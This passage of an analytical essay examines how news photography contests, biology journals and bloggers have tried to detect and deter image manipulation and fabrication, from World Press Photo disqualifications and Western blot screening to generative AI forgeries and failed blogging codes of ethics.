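- **Whole stories.** An entry can be a series, and Gary Knight, the 2014 jury chair, told BJP's *Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified* that one altered image had sunk an entire story. If photographers altered 2% of their pictures at random, about 18% of ten-picture stories would contain at least one.
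- **Subject.** The contest takes nature, sport and portraits as well as news. In 2015 sport suffered worst, and the jury gave two prizes for sports stories where it normally gave three.
- **Versions.** Some photographers apologised in 2016 for sending files they had prepared for gallery shows, so a newspaper may have run an unaltered version.

The first of these would make the contest's rate higher than the rate in ordinary news work. But entrants know that analysts will ask for the camera file, which would lower the contest's rate, since a photographer sending pictures to a busy news desk usually has no such worry. Nobody can say which effect is larger. World Press Photo admits that it does not know how many professional news photographers there are.

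The figures are better evidence about why people break the rule. Most of the excluded photographers had handed over the very file that gave them away, which someone trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. Most of what they removed was tiny (a mark on a body, a spot of reflected light), and several removals closely matched the examples of what not to do in the contest's guidance videos. Knight blamed laziness, and said one picture would have needed no alteration if the photographer had bent his knees a bit more. Boering thought software had made it easy to tidy a picture and photographers could not resist. Both men had a professional interest in believing their colleagues were careless rather than dishonest, but the fact that most of the photographers handed over the files supports them.

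### What photographers say they do

World Press Photo also surveyed entrants in 2015 and 2016. In the 2015 survey, 25% of the photojournalists who answered said they altered the content of their pictures at least sometimes. PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Disqualified 16% of Finalists This Year* (2016) reported this figure alongside that year's exclusions. More than half of respondents said they sometimes staged pictures by arranging a scene or asking people to repeat something.

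These numbers seem to conflict with the unanimity that Campbell found among editors. The questions may explain some of the gap, since a photographer might count removing dust as altering content, or posing someone for a portrait as staging, and the trade allows both. But people also tend to under-report what their colleagues disapprove of. The survey's 25% and the contest's 12% could both be accurate, because the survey counts photographers who ever do something, while the contest counts entries in which they did it.

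More photographers admitted to staging pictures than to altering them, and comparing files cannot detect staging. If a photographer asks a mourner to walk past the coffin again, the RAW file is still genuine. World Press Photo relies instead on captions, which must disclose any directions the photographer gave, and on fact-checkers who examine the winning work. In 2015 it gave a prize to Giovanni Troilo's series on the Belgian city of Charleroi, then withdrew the prize over falsified information. The city's mayor had been the first to challenge the series, in a letter.

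Two years later the photographer Ramin Talaie accused Hossein Fatemi of staging pictures in a prize-winning story about Iran. According to World Press Photo (2017), the accusation covered 23 pictures, but the foundation could investigate only the six in the winning story. It hired Santiago Lyon, a former director of photography at the AP, who spent hours interviewing Fatemi, Talaie and five people with direct knowledge of how Fatemi had made the pictures. The foundation required proof beyond reasonable doubt. After two weeks it decided that the evidence fell short, and Fatemi kept his prize.

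The analysts can catch a missing shadow every time, but an investigator with two weeks and a list of witnesses could not settle whether six scenes had been staged. The evidence of staging lies outside the image file, the same limit that typesetting software had. An organisation that enforces what it can check will therefore punish photographers more reliably for removing a shadow than for staging a scene, even though staging can mislead readers far more.

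Campbell suggested in 2014 that photographers should supply that evidence themselves, by openly recording what they had done to each picture and who had paid for the project. This resembled the provenance records that came later with smartphone video. He also noted that, of the organisations he contacted, only the French news agency Agence France-Presse had forensic software in-house. The others trusted their picture editors to notice when something looked wrong, and trusted the agencies whose pictures they bought. News organisations soon had fewer of those editors, as they cut full-time jobs.

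### Generated images and phone pictures

Campbell thought that forensic science had made it hard for amateurs to get a fake past an expert, and in 2014 he was probably right. Image generators then let anyone make convincing pictures. World Press Photo at first planned to admit AI-generated images to its Open Format category for experimental work. Photojournalists objected that this betrayed the purpose of the contest, and in November 2023 the foundation reversed the decision, as Domus' *World’s top photojournalism prize says no to AI-improved pictures* (2023) reported.

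The 2026 rules require every photograph to be made with a camera. They ban generated images and generative fill, which invents new content for a selected part of a picture, and entries that use either are automatically disqualified. They also ban AI enlargers such as Adobe's Super Resolution because these add detail the camera never recorded. Tools that reduce noise or adjust contrast automatically are still allowed "up to a limited extent", which the organisers and the jury determine. In 2024 the jury rejected two entries for heavy use of Adobe's Denoise, according to World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024). That year the analysts also examined three Open Format entries suspected of using generative AI and found no generative AI in them.

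The phone rule is the strictest. Entrants may submit smartphone pictures only if they took them in the standard shooting mode. Portrait mode, panorama, creative lighting effects and HDR, which merges several exposures to keep detail in bright and dark areas, all disqualify a picture. The aim is understandable, since the contest accepts only single exposures. But recent phones commonly merge several frames in standard mode too, without any notice to the user, so the rule excludes only the blending that the photographer chose. Campbell's objection has more force here than it had for ordinary cameras, because on a phone the file "as recorded by the camera" may already be a composite.

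Glyn Dewis' *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph*, a photographer's commentary on the 2026 rules, argues that they exclude a fair amount of ordinary, honest photography. Someone who had to shoot from far away and crop heavily can no longer enlarge the result with an AI tool. A photographer working in near darkness can reduce the noise but cannot know beforehand how much noise reduction a jury will accept. Anyone who shoots JPEGs and deletes the weaker frames to save space may be unable to produce the required seven consecutive frames. The phone rule is the harshest, because a photographer who left HDR on during an unrepeatable event cannot correct the mistake afterwards.

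World Press Photo has evidently decided that a clear rule is worth these losses. Its 2027 contest keeps the ban on generated images and generative fill, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The contest also remains open only to professionals who can document their status, for example with a press card or a published credit. These rules don't apply to a bystander who photographs the same event on the same phone, in any mode, and posts the picture online.

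## Scientific figures: what happened when researchers began editing their own images

Photoshop reached research laboratories in the same years as newsrooms, and biologists began making figures themselves that they had once prepared with professional photographers. The evidence about what followed is better than any from newspapers, because three biologists later searched two decades of published papers for suspect images, and one journal had meanwhile been checking every paper it accepted while most others checked few or none.

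### What a retouched blot hides

Much of the evidence concerns the Western blot, a test that shows whether a sample contains a particular protein and roughly how much. The researcher sorts each sample's proteins by size in a separate lane, then adds an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest and marks it as a dark band.

A news photograph usually accompanies a written account, but a blot in a biology paper is the result itself. Suppose a paper reports that a drug halves the amount of a protein, and the evidence is that the band in the treated lane is half as dark as its neighbour. If the author lightened that band on a computer, the author has invented the drug's effect, and readers have little other evidence to check. Most blots also include a loading control, a band for a protein that cells make in steady amounts, such as beta-actin, to show that every lane received the same quantity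 of sample. If the author copied the control from an old experiment, readers cannot tell whether the lanes are comparable.

Researchers wanted good-looking blots long before Photoshop. They exposed the same blot several times and picked the clearest version, or cut up a paper print and glued the lanes together, which usually left a visible black line. Morris Birnbaum, who ran a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, had trained in that period and never thought to look for tampering. "It's pretty hard to doctor film," he told Young (2008) in *Journals Find Fakery in Many Images Submitted to Support Research*. In 2005 an editor at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* spot-checked a figure by Kristin Roovers, a young researcher in Birnbaum's laboratory, and found the same bands pasted in repeatedly, some flipped, which a colleague of hers called "basic Photoshopping".

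### The Journal of Cell Biology starts looking

The *Journal of Cell Biology* began taking manuscripts electronically in December 2001. Its reviewers, the outside scientists who judge a paper before acceptance, had been receiving glossy prints of the figures. Now most of them printed the files in the office, and the printouts hid alterations that were visible on a screen. *Figure manipulation* (Rossner 2002), an editorial by the journal's managing editor, Mike Rossner, asked reviewers to look at the figures on screen as well. Rossner worried that reviewers would catch fewer altered pictures, not that authors were altering more. The switch to electronic files had weakened a pre-publication check, whether or not authors behaved any worse.

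Rossner had noticed the alterations by accident while reformatting an author's unusable PowerPoint files, according to Tompa in *Finding the false*. The Journal of Cell Biology's *History* reports that someone had changed the darkness of a single band in a Western blot, and that the original data showed this affected the conclusion. The journal withdrew its acceptance and from then on screened every image in every accepted paper.

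The Journal of Cell Biology published its rules in June 2003. Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature of an image. They may adjust brightness or contrast, but only across the whole image, and not so far that something in the original disappears. If they put lanes from different gels side by side, they must draw a line between them. Campbell found that news picture editors could not say where acceptable toning ended. Requiring adjustments to cover the whole image is a much clearer test, although an editor still has to judge whether heavy contrast has wiped out a faint band.

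To check a figure, an editor opens it in Photoshop and adjusts the brightness and contrast. Brightness in a digital image usually runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If an author pastes a patch with a background of 252 onto a blot with a background of 250, both look white. When the editor stretches the contrast so that 245 becomes black and 255 stays white, the patch's background becomes about 179 and the blot's about 128, and the outline of the patch appears. The check takes about 30 minutes a paper, and if anything looks wrong, the journal asks for the original data.

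Rossner told Nature (2005) that roughly 20% of the papers his journal accepted had at least one figure that had to be remade, nearly always because the authors hadn't known the rules. The journal has withdrawn about 1% of its acceptances because an alteration affected the findings or the authors could not produce the originals. By May 2008 its editors had identified 250 papers with questionable figures and rejected 25. If those 25 were 1% of the papers screened, the journal had screened about 2,500 and questioned 10% of them, half of Rossner's 2005 estimate. Authors may have learned the rules in between, or "questionable" may have been a narrower category than "needs remaking".

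*Nature* described a case of innocent alteration in a paper from a different journal. Motoshi Sawada, a postdoctoral researcher in Milwaukee, had cut a band out of one place on a blot and pasted it into another, and had used the same bands in two figures. A scientist in the field noticed straight lines on either side of some bands. Sawada said that one change was a mistake and that he had made the others for clarity, thinking this was acceptable. He and the head of his laboratory checked the original data, which supported the paper's conclusions, and published corrected figures.

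### Two decades of papers, checked by eye

Screening at one journal could not show how common the problem was elsewhere. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) examined 20,621 papers that contained the term "Western blot" and had appeared in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Elisabeth Bik looked through the photographic images in every paper. When something seemed odd, she checked it using only the colour-adjustment tool in a Mac's picture viewer. Her two co-authors then reviewed her findings independently. They counted a paper as having inappropriate duplication only if all three agreed, which they did for about 90% of the papers she had picked out.

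Bik and her colleagues found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8%. In 230 of these, researchers had used the same picture for different experiments, which could easily be a slip. In 356 they had also shifted, rotated or reversed the copy, and in 196 they had altered the image itself, for example by copying a band from one lane into another. The last two kinds take some effort, so they are more likely to be deliberate, but Bik and her colleagues could not establish intent in any single case.

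Bik's count excluded spliced lanes and cleaned-up backgrounds, which the *Journal of Cell Biology* would not accept. It also excluded all graphs and any pictures that authors had reused from other papers. Nobody knows how many duplications Bik missed.

None of the 194 papers from 1995 contained duplicated images, and the share that did stayed below 2% until 2002. It reached 3.6% in 2003 and remained at around 4% or above afterwards. The 16 journals the team sampled for all 20 years showed much the same pattern, except that their rate fell to 2.2% in 2014.

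For 559 of the papers they had flagged, Bik and her colleagues also searched other papers by the same first and last authors, 2,425 in all. Of these, 11.1% contained duplications, about three times the original rate. For 39% of the 559, they found at least one more problem paper, so many of the faults seem to come from the way particular people prepare figures.

### Why the rate rose around 2003

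Bik and colleagues suggested several causes of image duplication, including the loss of the photographers. A photographer who prepared a figure with the author could notice that two panels were the same. Co-authors do not seem to have taken over this check. Papers with duplicated images had about seven authors on average, and papers with more authors were no less likely to contain duplications.

The date fits this explanation better than it fits the arrival of software alone, because Photoshop had been on sale since 1990. Journals moved to electronic figures in the early 2000s, when an author could most easily prepare a whole figure on a computer. But at the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates fraud in federally funded biomedical research, the share of allegations involving images had already risen from 2.5% in 1989–90 to nearly 26% in 2001, *Nature* reported. Accusations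 depend on somebody noticing, so they are a poor measure of how often people cheat, but they suggest that altered images were not new in 2003.

Part of the rise could also come from sharper images. Older papers often have low-resolution figures, in which a copied band is hard to spot. If journals began receiving sharper files just as authors took over from photographers, Bik would have found more duplications after the switch even if authors' conduct had not changed. This is hard to rule out because the yearly data combine all three kinds of duplication. Poor resolution should hide a copied band much better than a whole panel that appears twice, so separate trends for each kind would help.

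Another possible explanation is electronic submission, which removed postal costs that had put off researchers in some countries. In *PLoS One*, the journal that supplied about two-fifths of the sample, papers from China contained duplications 1.89 times as often as expected from their number, and papers from the United States 0.60 times as often. This fits the explanation, but the data come from a single journal in 2013 and 2014. Increasing competition may also have made researchers careless or dishonest. *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* (Fanelli, Costas and colleagues, 2018) compared 346 problem papers from *PLoS One* with clean papers published just before and after them. The researchers' country predicted duplications, but how much they published did not. Simple duplications had almost no link to any of the factors tested, as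 one would expect if most were mistakes.

### The gap between journals

Only 0.3% of the papers from the *Journal of Cell Biology* had duplicated images, compared with 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*, the highest rate in the study. Bik and colleagues took this as a sign that screening works. The evidence is weaker than the fortyfold gap suggests. No journal except *PLoS One* contributed more than 1,070 papers, so 0.3% means at most three papers. The study also did not adjust for some journals printing more figures per paper, which gives duplications more chances to occur.

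The *Journal of Cell Biology* is also selective, and researchers may take more care over a paper for a prestigious journal. Bik and colleagues found slightly fewer duplications in journals with a higher impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Bucci (2018), in *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, found no such link. He ran software over 1,364 open-access papers, had the results checked by eye, and judged 5.7% of the papers suspect. But the papers came from 451 journals, about three from each, so his sample could hardly have revealed a pattern across journals.

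Dishonest authors can also submit to another journal. Rossner told Young that after his journal withdrew one acceptance, a journal overseas published the paper with the same faults. Cases like this would lower the rate of bad papers at the journal that screens without removing any from the literature. Bik and colleagues therefore called for all journals to act together. Punishment by funders was limited in a similar way. The Office of Research Integrity made Roovers ineligible for US government grants for five years, but she found a post at an institute in Canada, outside its jurisdiction.

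I would put more weight on what the editors actually caught.

The *Journal of Cell Biology* stopped about 1% of accepted papers because of their images, after reviewers had approved them. Screening clearly kept some bad figures out of the journal, even if it cannot explain the whole gap.

### Screening for show

Many journals copied the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s rules into their instructions to authors, but only a few checked every image. In 2008, Young found editors doing much less than that.

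| Journal | What it checked | What its editors reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* and its sister research journals | Two papers per issue, chosen at random | No rejections |
| *Journal of Biological Chemistry* | 20 to 30 papers a year that editors already suspected, using software | About six serious investigations in a year, a couple of which confirmed improper changes |
| *Journal of Clinical Investigation* | Spot checks | Signs of tampering in 10 to 20 accepted papers a year, out of 300 to 350 published |

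The first row shows that a small random check can reveal little. If one paper in a hundred deserves rejection, a monthly journal that checks two papers per issue will find such a paper about once every four years.

Rossner complained in 2008 that some publishers wanted to look as if they were dealing with image manipulation. Cadmus, a publishing-services company, sold software that checked images automatically. In an early demonstration at Rockefeller University Press, the software missed deleted bands and large copied areas. Two prominent journals bought the service anyway. One publisher told Rossner that the software had a 20% success rate in its tests, and the other would not show him its results. In a later test, the software caught 10 of 22 images that people had already identified as manipulated. At that rate, a journal that checked one paper in ten would catch fewer than 5% of its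 altered images.

The publishers argued that this was better than nothing. Rossner thought it was worse than nothing, because readers would assume someone had checked the pictures properly. The publishers would have a good case if the software only added to existing checks, but Rossner had heard of editors who decided against checking by eye because they could buy the software. He had a small financial stake, since his university had licensed his screening method and paid him a share of the income, though he also gave the method free to any editor who asked.

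### Automated screening and paper mills

The software has improved since then. The American Society for Microbiology has employed specialists to check figures since 2013, but they had no reliable way of finding duplicates. In 2023 the society began using Imagetwin, which compares a paper's images with one another and with a database of published images. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of its use at the society's 15 journals. A specialist inspected the images the program flagged, then subtracted one from the other in Photoshop, as World Press Photo's analysts do.

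Screening of 2,627 accepted papers found image problems in 410. Of these, 248 involved duplication, and most of the rest had lanes that authors had spliced together without saying so. The most common causes were placeholder images that authors forgot to replace and control images that they reused on purpose. Authors resolved nearly all the cases, and the journals withdrew six acceptances. Resolving a problem took an average of 1.5 hours of staff time before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards, so checking early also saves money.

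Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that image duplication has not become more common since Bik's study, because they found it in 3.9% of papers and she found it in 3.8%. But their percentage is 248 out of all 6,416 accepted papers, including those with no images that Imagetwin could screen, while Bik sampled only papers that mentioned Western blots. Among the papers that Imagetwin screened, the rate was 9.4%. This higher rate doesn't prove an increase, because software finds duplicates that people miss and these papers had not yet been through correction.

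Comparing images with a database matters most for catching paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers to researchers who need publications. Mills reuse pictures from earlier papers, and a reviewer reading one paper has almost no chance of recognising an image from another. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, came across such reuse while looking for treatments for brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals, but none works in patients. The team stopped its review and checked the images in 608 studies. It found problems in 243 papers (40%), and 133 papers shared images with other papers.

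The 40% applies to one field, which the team investigated because its results looked too good, and duplication does not prove that a mill wrote a paper. By July 2025 publishers had corrected 55 of the 243 papers and retracted 19. Editors who decided against screening had told Tompa that other scientists would expose fakes when they failed to repeat the experiments, but in this field that had mostly not happened.

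### Generated blots

In 2005 Rossner told *Nature* that journals were fortunate that most students and postdocs were "not that good in Photoshop yet". Image generators have since removed the need for that skill, and journals cannot rely on detectors to catch the fakes. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) tested three free detectors on 48 generated blots and 48 real ones. The most sensitive caught 96% of the generated blots but also flagged 46% of the real ones. At those rates, if 40 out of every 1,000 submitted blots were fake, it would catch 38 and wrongly flag about 440 genuine ones.

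Newer generators can also alter images of real results. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used plain-language prompts to have ChatGPT Images 2.0 alter 52 published images of Western blots and mouse tumours, for example by reversing a protein's trend while leaving the background alone. Each forgery took about 5 to 10 attempts. When 24 researchers with PhDs who regularly review papers judged a mix of real and altered images, they were right 50.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. They labelled 38.5% of the forgeries and 38.5% of the real images as fake. Given one forgery and one real image, the best of three commercial detectors would rate the forgery as more suspicious about 79% of the time.

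The team discarded failed attempts, so the test shows what a persistent forger can achieve, not how often forgeries succeed. The reviewers had no forensic training, and the detectors were built for everyday pictures. Better detectors may come, as *Rescind* (2026) offers a large set of artificially manipulated biomedical images for training them. Raising the contrast exposes the edge of a pasted patch, but a generator that redraws the whole picture need not leave one.

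Luo and colleagues want journals to demand uncropped original images with every submission. The *Journal of Cell Biology* has asked for originals since 2002, but only when a figure looks wrong or is too blurred to check. Rockefeller University Press's *Editorial Policies* still require the journal to screen every accepted paper, and authors must now document any use of AI to generate content. A forger can generate a fake original too, but would have to make a full membrane that matches every cropped figure in the paper. Journals can insist on seeing originals because researchers need their papers accepted.

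## Blogging: publishing without an editor

Bloggers, unlike researchers and news photographers, needed nobody's approval to publish. From 1999, free services such as Blogger let anyone with an internet connection publish on the web without technical skills. Several people wrote codes of ethics for bloggers, but hardly anyone adopted them. Linking to sources did become common, and so, less widely, did correcting mistakes in public. Readers and rival bloggers could enforce these habits only by embarrassing people, which worked much better on television networks than on bloggers.

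### What the software removed and what it added

A blog, short for weblog, is a web page of dated entries with the newest at the top. There were very few in 1998 and thousands by 2000, according to the International Symposium on Online Journalism's *The State of Blog Journalism* (2004). By spring 2006 about 12 million American adults kept one. In *Bloggers*, a survey for the Pew Internet & American Life Project, Lenhart and Fox (2006) found that 54% of bloggers had never published anywhere else.

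Most bloggers had therefore never had an editor, but the lack of one also changed what trained journalists did. In *The ethics of blogging*, the journalist Felix Salmon admitted that he had linked on his blog to a page accusing an acquaintance of copying computer code. He hadn't asked the man about it, even though the man always answered his emails promptly. Salmon wrote that he "would never dream" of sending a newspaper such an item without talking to everyone involved.

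Bloggers also had no employer to pay if someone sued them. In a 2004 article for Poynter, a journalism training institute, Steve Outing warned that libel suits would ruin some solo bloggers, and he was surprised that it hadn't happened yet. He suggested that bloggers have someone else read each post, even if only just after publication. Some bloggers told him that their readers already did this. Outing agreed that readers caught mistakes quickly, but he pointed out that a libel can do damage in even one day online.

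Bloggers could also do things that a newspaper in 1980 could not. They could link to a document so that readers could check whether it supported the claim. Readers who knew more than the author could add what they knew in the comments. A newspaper printed its correction a day later, when some readers of the original would miss it, but a blogger could correct the entry itself within minutes. Bloggers could just as easily change an entry without telling anyone, which is why most proposed codes addressed corrections.

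Some group blogs used software to do part of an editor's job. On Slashdot, a technology site, members submitted stories, a small group of editors chose among them, and members rated the comments from −1 to 5. A reader could reduce a thousand comments to about a hundred by viewing only those rated 5. The ratings could hide abuse, but only after it was published, and they measured members' opinions of a comment rather than its accuracy.

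### The codes

Rebecca Blood, an early blogger, published six rules in 2002, which included linking to any material mentioned, correcting errors publicly and disclosing conflicts of interest. In April 2003 Jonathan Dube, who ran the website Cyberjournalist, adapted the code of the Society of Professional Journalists for bloggers. *A Blogger's Code of Ethics?* reprints his version, which has three headings: be honest and fair, minimise harm, and be accountable. Dube told bloggers never to plagiarise, to link to sources where feasible and to expose the unethical practices of other bloggers. He was more lenient than newspapers about photographs, and let bloggers alter a photograph's content if they disclosed the change.

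Dube's code and Blood's rules had little effect. In January 2005 Blood told the Associated Press that she knew of fewer than 10 bloggers who had adopted her guidelines by linking to them. *If I Break a Rule, What Do I Do, Fire Myself?* (Perlmutter and Schoen, 2007) looked at 30 political blogs and found that only a few had a code of any kind, stated or implied. Those codes had little in common beyond a concern for accuracy, credibility and etiquette. The sample is small, but political blogs were among the closest to journalism, so codes were probably even rarer on other blogs.

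Martin Kuhn, a researcher who proposed a code of his own, thought earlier codes had failed because they suited only blogs that resembled journalism. In the Pew survey, 37% of bloggers wrote mainly about their own lives and only 11% mainly about politics, which supports his view. Kuhn based his rules on what all blogs shared, such as comments and links, and recorded the debate on his blog, *Shameless Self Promotion* (2007). Under his rules, bloggers should reveal their identity, with a photograph if possible, and never remove a comment. Jessamyn West, a librarian and blogger, replied that when photographs of her had been prominent on her site, strangers had sent her pictures of their genitals. She also asked whether she would have to keep hateful comments. When Kuhn presented the code to media scholars in August 2005, many asked how anyone could enforce it, and he had no definite answer.

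David Weinberger, a blogger and fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, objected to having a code of ethics for bloggers. In *Fact-based ethics for bloggers* (2006), on his site Joho the Blog, he wrote that such a code made about as much sense as one for "people who say things". In conversation, people already expect one another not to lie and to mention a bias, without a written code. If blogging is more like talking than like working for a newspaper, a professional code doesn't suit it.

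Weinberger still proposed rules of thumb, which he derived from facts about the medium and set out in Joho the Blog. Posts stay online for years, so bloggers should correct them. Other people link to posts, so an author who changes one should mark the change, or the links to it may stop making sense. Readers who follow a link to a post may know nothing about its author, so the author should link to a disclosure statement. These facts also limit his comparison of blogging with talk. Unlike a remark to a friend, who knows the speaker and usually keeps no record, a blog post can damage a stranger's reputation for years, which makes it much closer to a newspaper article.

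### The 2007 code of conduct

The best-known attempt came after Kathy Sierra, a prominent technology blogger, received death threats in 2007 and cancelled an appearance at a conference organised by the publisher Tim O'Reilly. O'Reilly drafted a code of conduct that April. Computerworld's *O'Reilly proposes blogging code of conduct* reported that bloggers who signed up would delete abusive comments, refuse anonymous ones and write nothing online that they would not say in person. They could display a sheriff-style badge reading "civility enforced", and blogs that preferred no rules could display an "anything goes" badge. Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, put the draft on a wiki for comment.

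Some people welcomed the code, including Rule (2007), who wrote in *Blogging Code of Conduct* that it was "about damn time", but most prominent bloggers who responded did not. Robert Scoble disliked the pressure to sign and didn't want to settle disputes in private. Michael Arrington, who ran the technology site TechCrunch, said that the people supporting the code scared him more than the death threats he had received.

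The software developer Tim Bray, who was sympathetic, made the most useful criticism. In *Code of Conduct*, Bray (2007) kept only the first of O'Reilly's seven points, that people are responsible for what appears on their own sites. He thought the others were mostly good advice, but that each required a judgement no rule could settle. People disagree about what counts as abuse, for example. Taking a quarrel offline is sometimes wise, but if a company ignores a complaint for months and asks to talk privately only once the complaint is public, readers deserve to see how the dispute ends.

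O'Reilly wanted bloggers to delete abusive comments and Kuhn wanted them never to delete any, so no blogger could have followed both. Another writer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2007) suggested many codes for different communities. Weinberger welcomed O'Reilly's proposal on the same grounds. In Joho the Blog's *Blogger Codes of Conduct*, he said he was adding the guidelines of BlogHer, a site for women bloggers, to his own comment form. That sort of rule could work because a blog's owner could delete visitors' comments, but the owner had no such power over other blogs.

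Sierra herself thought a code would do no good because the threats had appeared on sites she did not control. O'Reilly disagreed because he thought civility would spread, according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *About that Code of Conduct*. *About that Code of Conduct* argued that everything depended on enforcement, which badges would not provide. One of Bray's readers made the same point about a hypothetical teenage vandal who "doesn't read Codes of Conduct".

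Newspapers enforced the Society of Professional Journalists' code by making it a workplace rule, but bloggers had no employer to do the same. Perlmutter and Schoen quoted one blogger who asked whether he was supposed to fire himself if he broke a rule.

### What bloggers said they did

Some bloggers followed journalists' habits even without codes. Lenhart and Fox interviewed 233 American bloggers by telephone between July 2005 and February 2006. The percentages have a margin of error of seven points, and each row leaves out people who said the question did not apply or gave no answer.

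| How often bloggers said they did this | Often | Sometimes | Hardly ever | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent extra time trying to verify facts | 35% | 21% | 14% | 28% |
| Linked to original sources | 35% | 22% | 14% | 27% |
| Quoted people or other media directly | 15% | 25% | 13% | 41% |
| Posted corrections | 11% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| Got permission to post copyrighted material | 12% | 8% | 11% | 50% |

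Some of these answers are easy to excuse, since people writing about their holidays have few facts to verify, and someone who never posts a correction may not have noticed a mistake. Others are probably too favourable, since few people like to tell an interviewer that they don't check what they publish. About a third (34%) considered their blog a form of journalism, which implies some four million people among 12 million bloggers. Newspapers' rules had never bound most of them, so those rules already covered a much smaller share of the work that its authors regarded as journalism.

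Bloggers had their own reasons to check facts. Lenhart told TechNewsWorld that they wanted readers to trust them. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor and blogger, told the Associated Press that bloggers who didn't link to their sources weren't taken seriously, whereas traditional news organisations had no rule about linking. Readers can easily see whether a post links to its sources, but they can't tell from an article whether the reporter phoned someone to check a fact.

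Cenite, Detenber, Koh and colleagues (2009), in *Doing the right thing online*, asked 1,224 bloggers around the world about four principles: telling the truth, attribution (crediting sources and not plagiarising), minimising harm, and accountability. The study compared personal bloggers, who mostly kept online diaries, with non-personal bloggers, who wrote about subjects such as politics and technology.

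| | Personal bloggers | Non-personal bloggers |
|---|---|---|
| Valued most | Attribution | Attribution and truth-telling, about equally |
| Next | Minimising harm, then truth-telling | Minimising harm |
| Valued least | Accountability | Accountability |
| What they said they did | Avoided harm more often than they credited sources | Credited sources, told the truth and avoided harm about equally often |

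The differences make sense, because many personal bloggers wrote for people they knew and didn't want to hurt, while non-personal bloggers wanted strangers to take them seriously. Both groups practised accountability least, which here included answering to the public, accepting the consequences and revealing conflicts of interest. Cenite and colleagues thought bloggers might believe that nobody could sue them, or might not much mind losing a reader they had never met. Disclosing payment, a form of accountability, was one of the few things that regulators later required of bloggers.

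Respondents supported the idea of a code of ethics, although few blogs had one. Koh said the survey had found "no shocking lack of ethics" but added that a code without sanctions might be little more than a set of ideals. The survey can't show how bloggers in general behaved. Cenite and colleagues sought out particular kinds of blogger instead of sampling at random, and 65% of respondents were American. They also relied on what bloggers said about themselves, without checking any blogs. The ranking of the four principles is more trustworthy than any estimate of how often people followed them, because exaggerating all four equally would not change their order.

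### Enforcement by outsiders

Singer (2007), in *Contested Autonomy*, argues that bloggers and journalists believe in much the same norms, above all truth and openness about how they know things, but enforce them differently. Journalists verify a claim before publication, and editors and colleagues hold them to it. Bloggers publish first and expect others to dispute, extend or refute what they wrote. They treat journalists the same way, though journalists had been used to judging their own conduct. Singer based this on codes and recent cases and called for research to test it. Her leading example is the 2004 dispute over memos about George W. Bush's military service.

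On 8 September 2004, weeks before the presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes II* reported that Bush had received favourable treatment in the Texas Air National Guard. Its evidence included memos supposedly written in the early 1970s by Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, Bush's late commander. According to SMU's *The Killian Documents and 60 Minutes*, document experts had expressed reservations to CBS before the broadcast, but the producer, Mary Mapes, and others ignored them. CBS overrode its own pre-publication check, much as the *Washington Post* had let its checks lapse on Janet Cooke's story.

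The first post attacking the memos appeared on Free Republic, a conservative website, 19 minutes into the programme. Nearly four hours later, a Republican lawyer posting there as "Buckhead" argued that the memos were in a proportional typeface, which typewriters of the time didn't produce. The next day Charles Johnson, a Los Angeles blogger who knew typography, typed one memo into Microsoft Word on the default settings and got what looked like an exact match. Another blogger interviewed a typeface expert. The blog Power Line pointed out that an officer described in a 1973 memo as putting pressure on Killian had retired a year and a half earlier.

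By 10 September the doubts were on the front page of the *Washington Post*, as Slate's *Rather Suspicious* (2004) reported. CBS defended the story for 12 days and then conceded that it could not vouch for the memos. An independent panel found that the network had failed to follow basic journalistic standards. According to PBS (2005), the panel's reasons for the failure included competitive pressure and too much deference to Mapes and to the anchor, Dan Rather. CBS fired Mapes and demanded the resignations of three executives, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Independent review of CBS Bush report scathing*.

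Singer suggests that the CBS executives lost their jobs because of both their profession and bloggers. More exactly, bloggers found the problem, reporters at other organisations investigated it, and CBS punished its own staff. Christopher Isham, chief of investigations at ABC News, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Blogs look burly after kicking sand on CBS*) that blogs had first alerted his team, but that ABC could do some things they couldn't. Dan Gillmor, a newspaper columnist, thought that without blogs the doubters would have phoned every reporter they could reach. He may be right that the story would still have come out, though probably not within two days.

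The same division of labour appeared when bloggers spotted the cloned smoke in Adnan Hajj's photograph of Beirut and Reuters dropped him. Outside criticism worked because the organisation being criticised had a reputation to protect and could dismiss people.

### When bloggers were wrong

*Blog-Gate* (Pein, 2005) re-examined the memo affair for the *Columbia Journalism Review* and found that the bloggers had made many of CBS's mistakes. Several wrongly insisted that typewriters of the period could not produce the small raised "th" in the memos. Joseph Newcomer, a computer scientist who repeated the Word experiment, announced that he was certain the memos were forgeries, and within days he was on national television. Pein objected that anyone can copy almost any document in Word. This is too dismissive, since Johnson had matched the memo using Word's default settings, and few documents typed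 in 1972 would match those by chance. But Pein was right that nobody could authenticate or rule out a photocopy of a lost original with complete certainty.

The bloggers' treatment of David Hailey is a better test of whether they could police themselves. Hailey, who taught technical writing at Utah State University, concluded that the memos might have been typed, but pointed out that this did not make them genuine. Someone found a draft of his analysis on a university website, and the conservative blog Wizbang, misreading the evidence, called him a "liar, fraud, and charlatan". Emails filled Hailey's inbox, and anonymous callers demanded that the university dismiss him. While the bloggers' readers were putting pressure on his employer, he had no editor to complain to about Wizbang.

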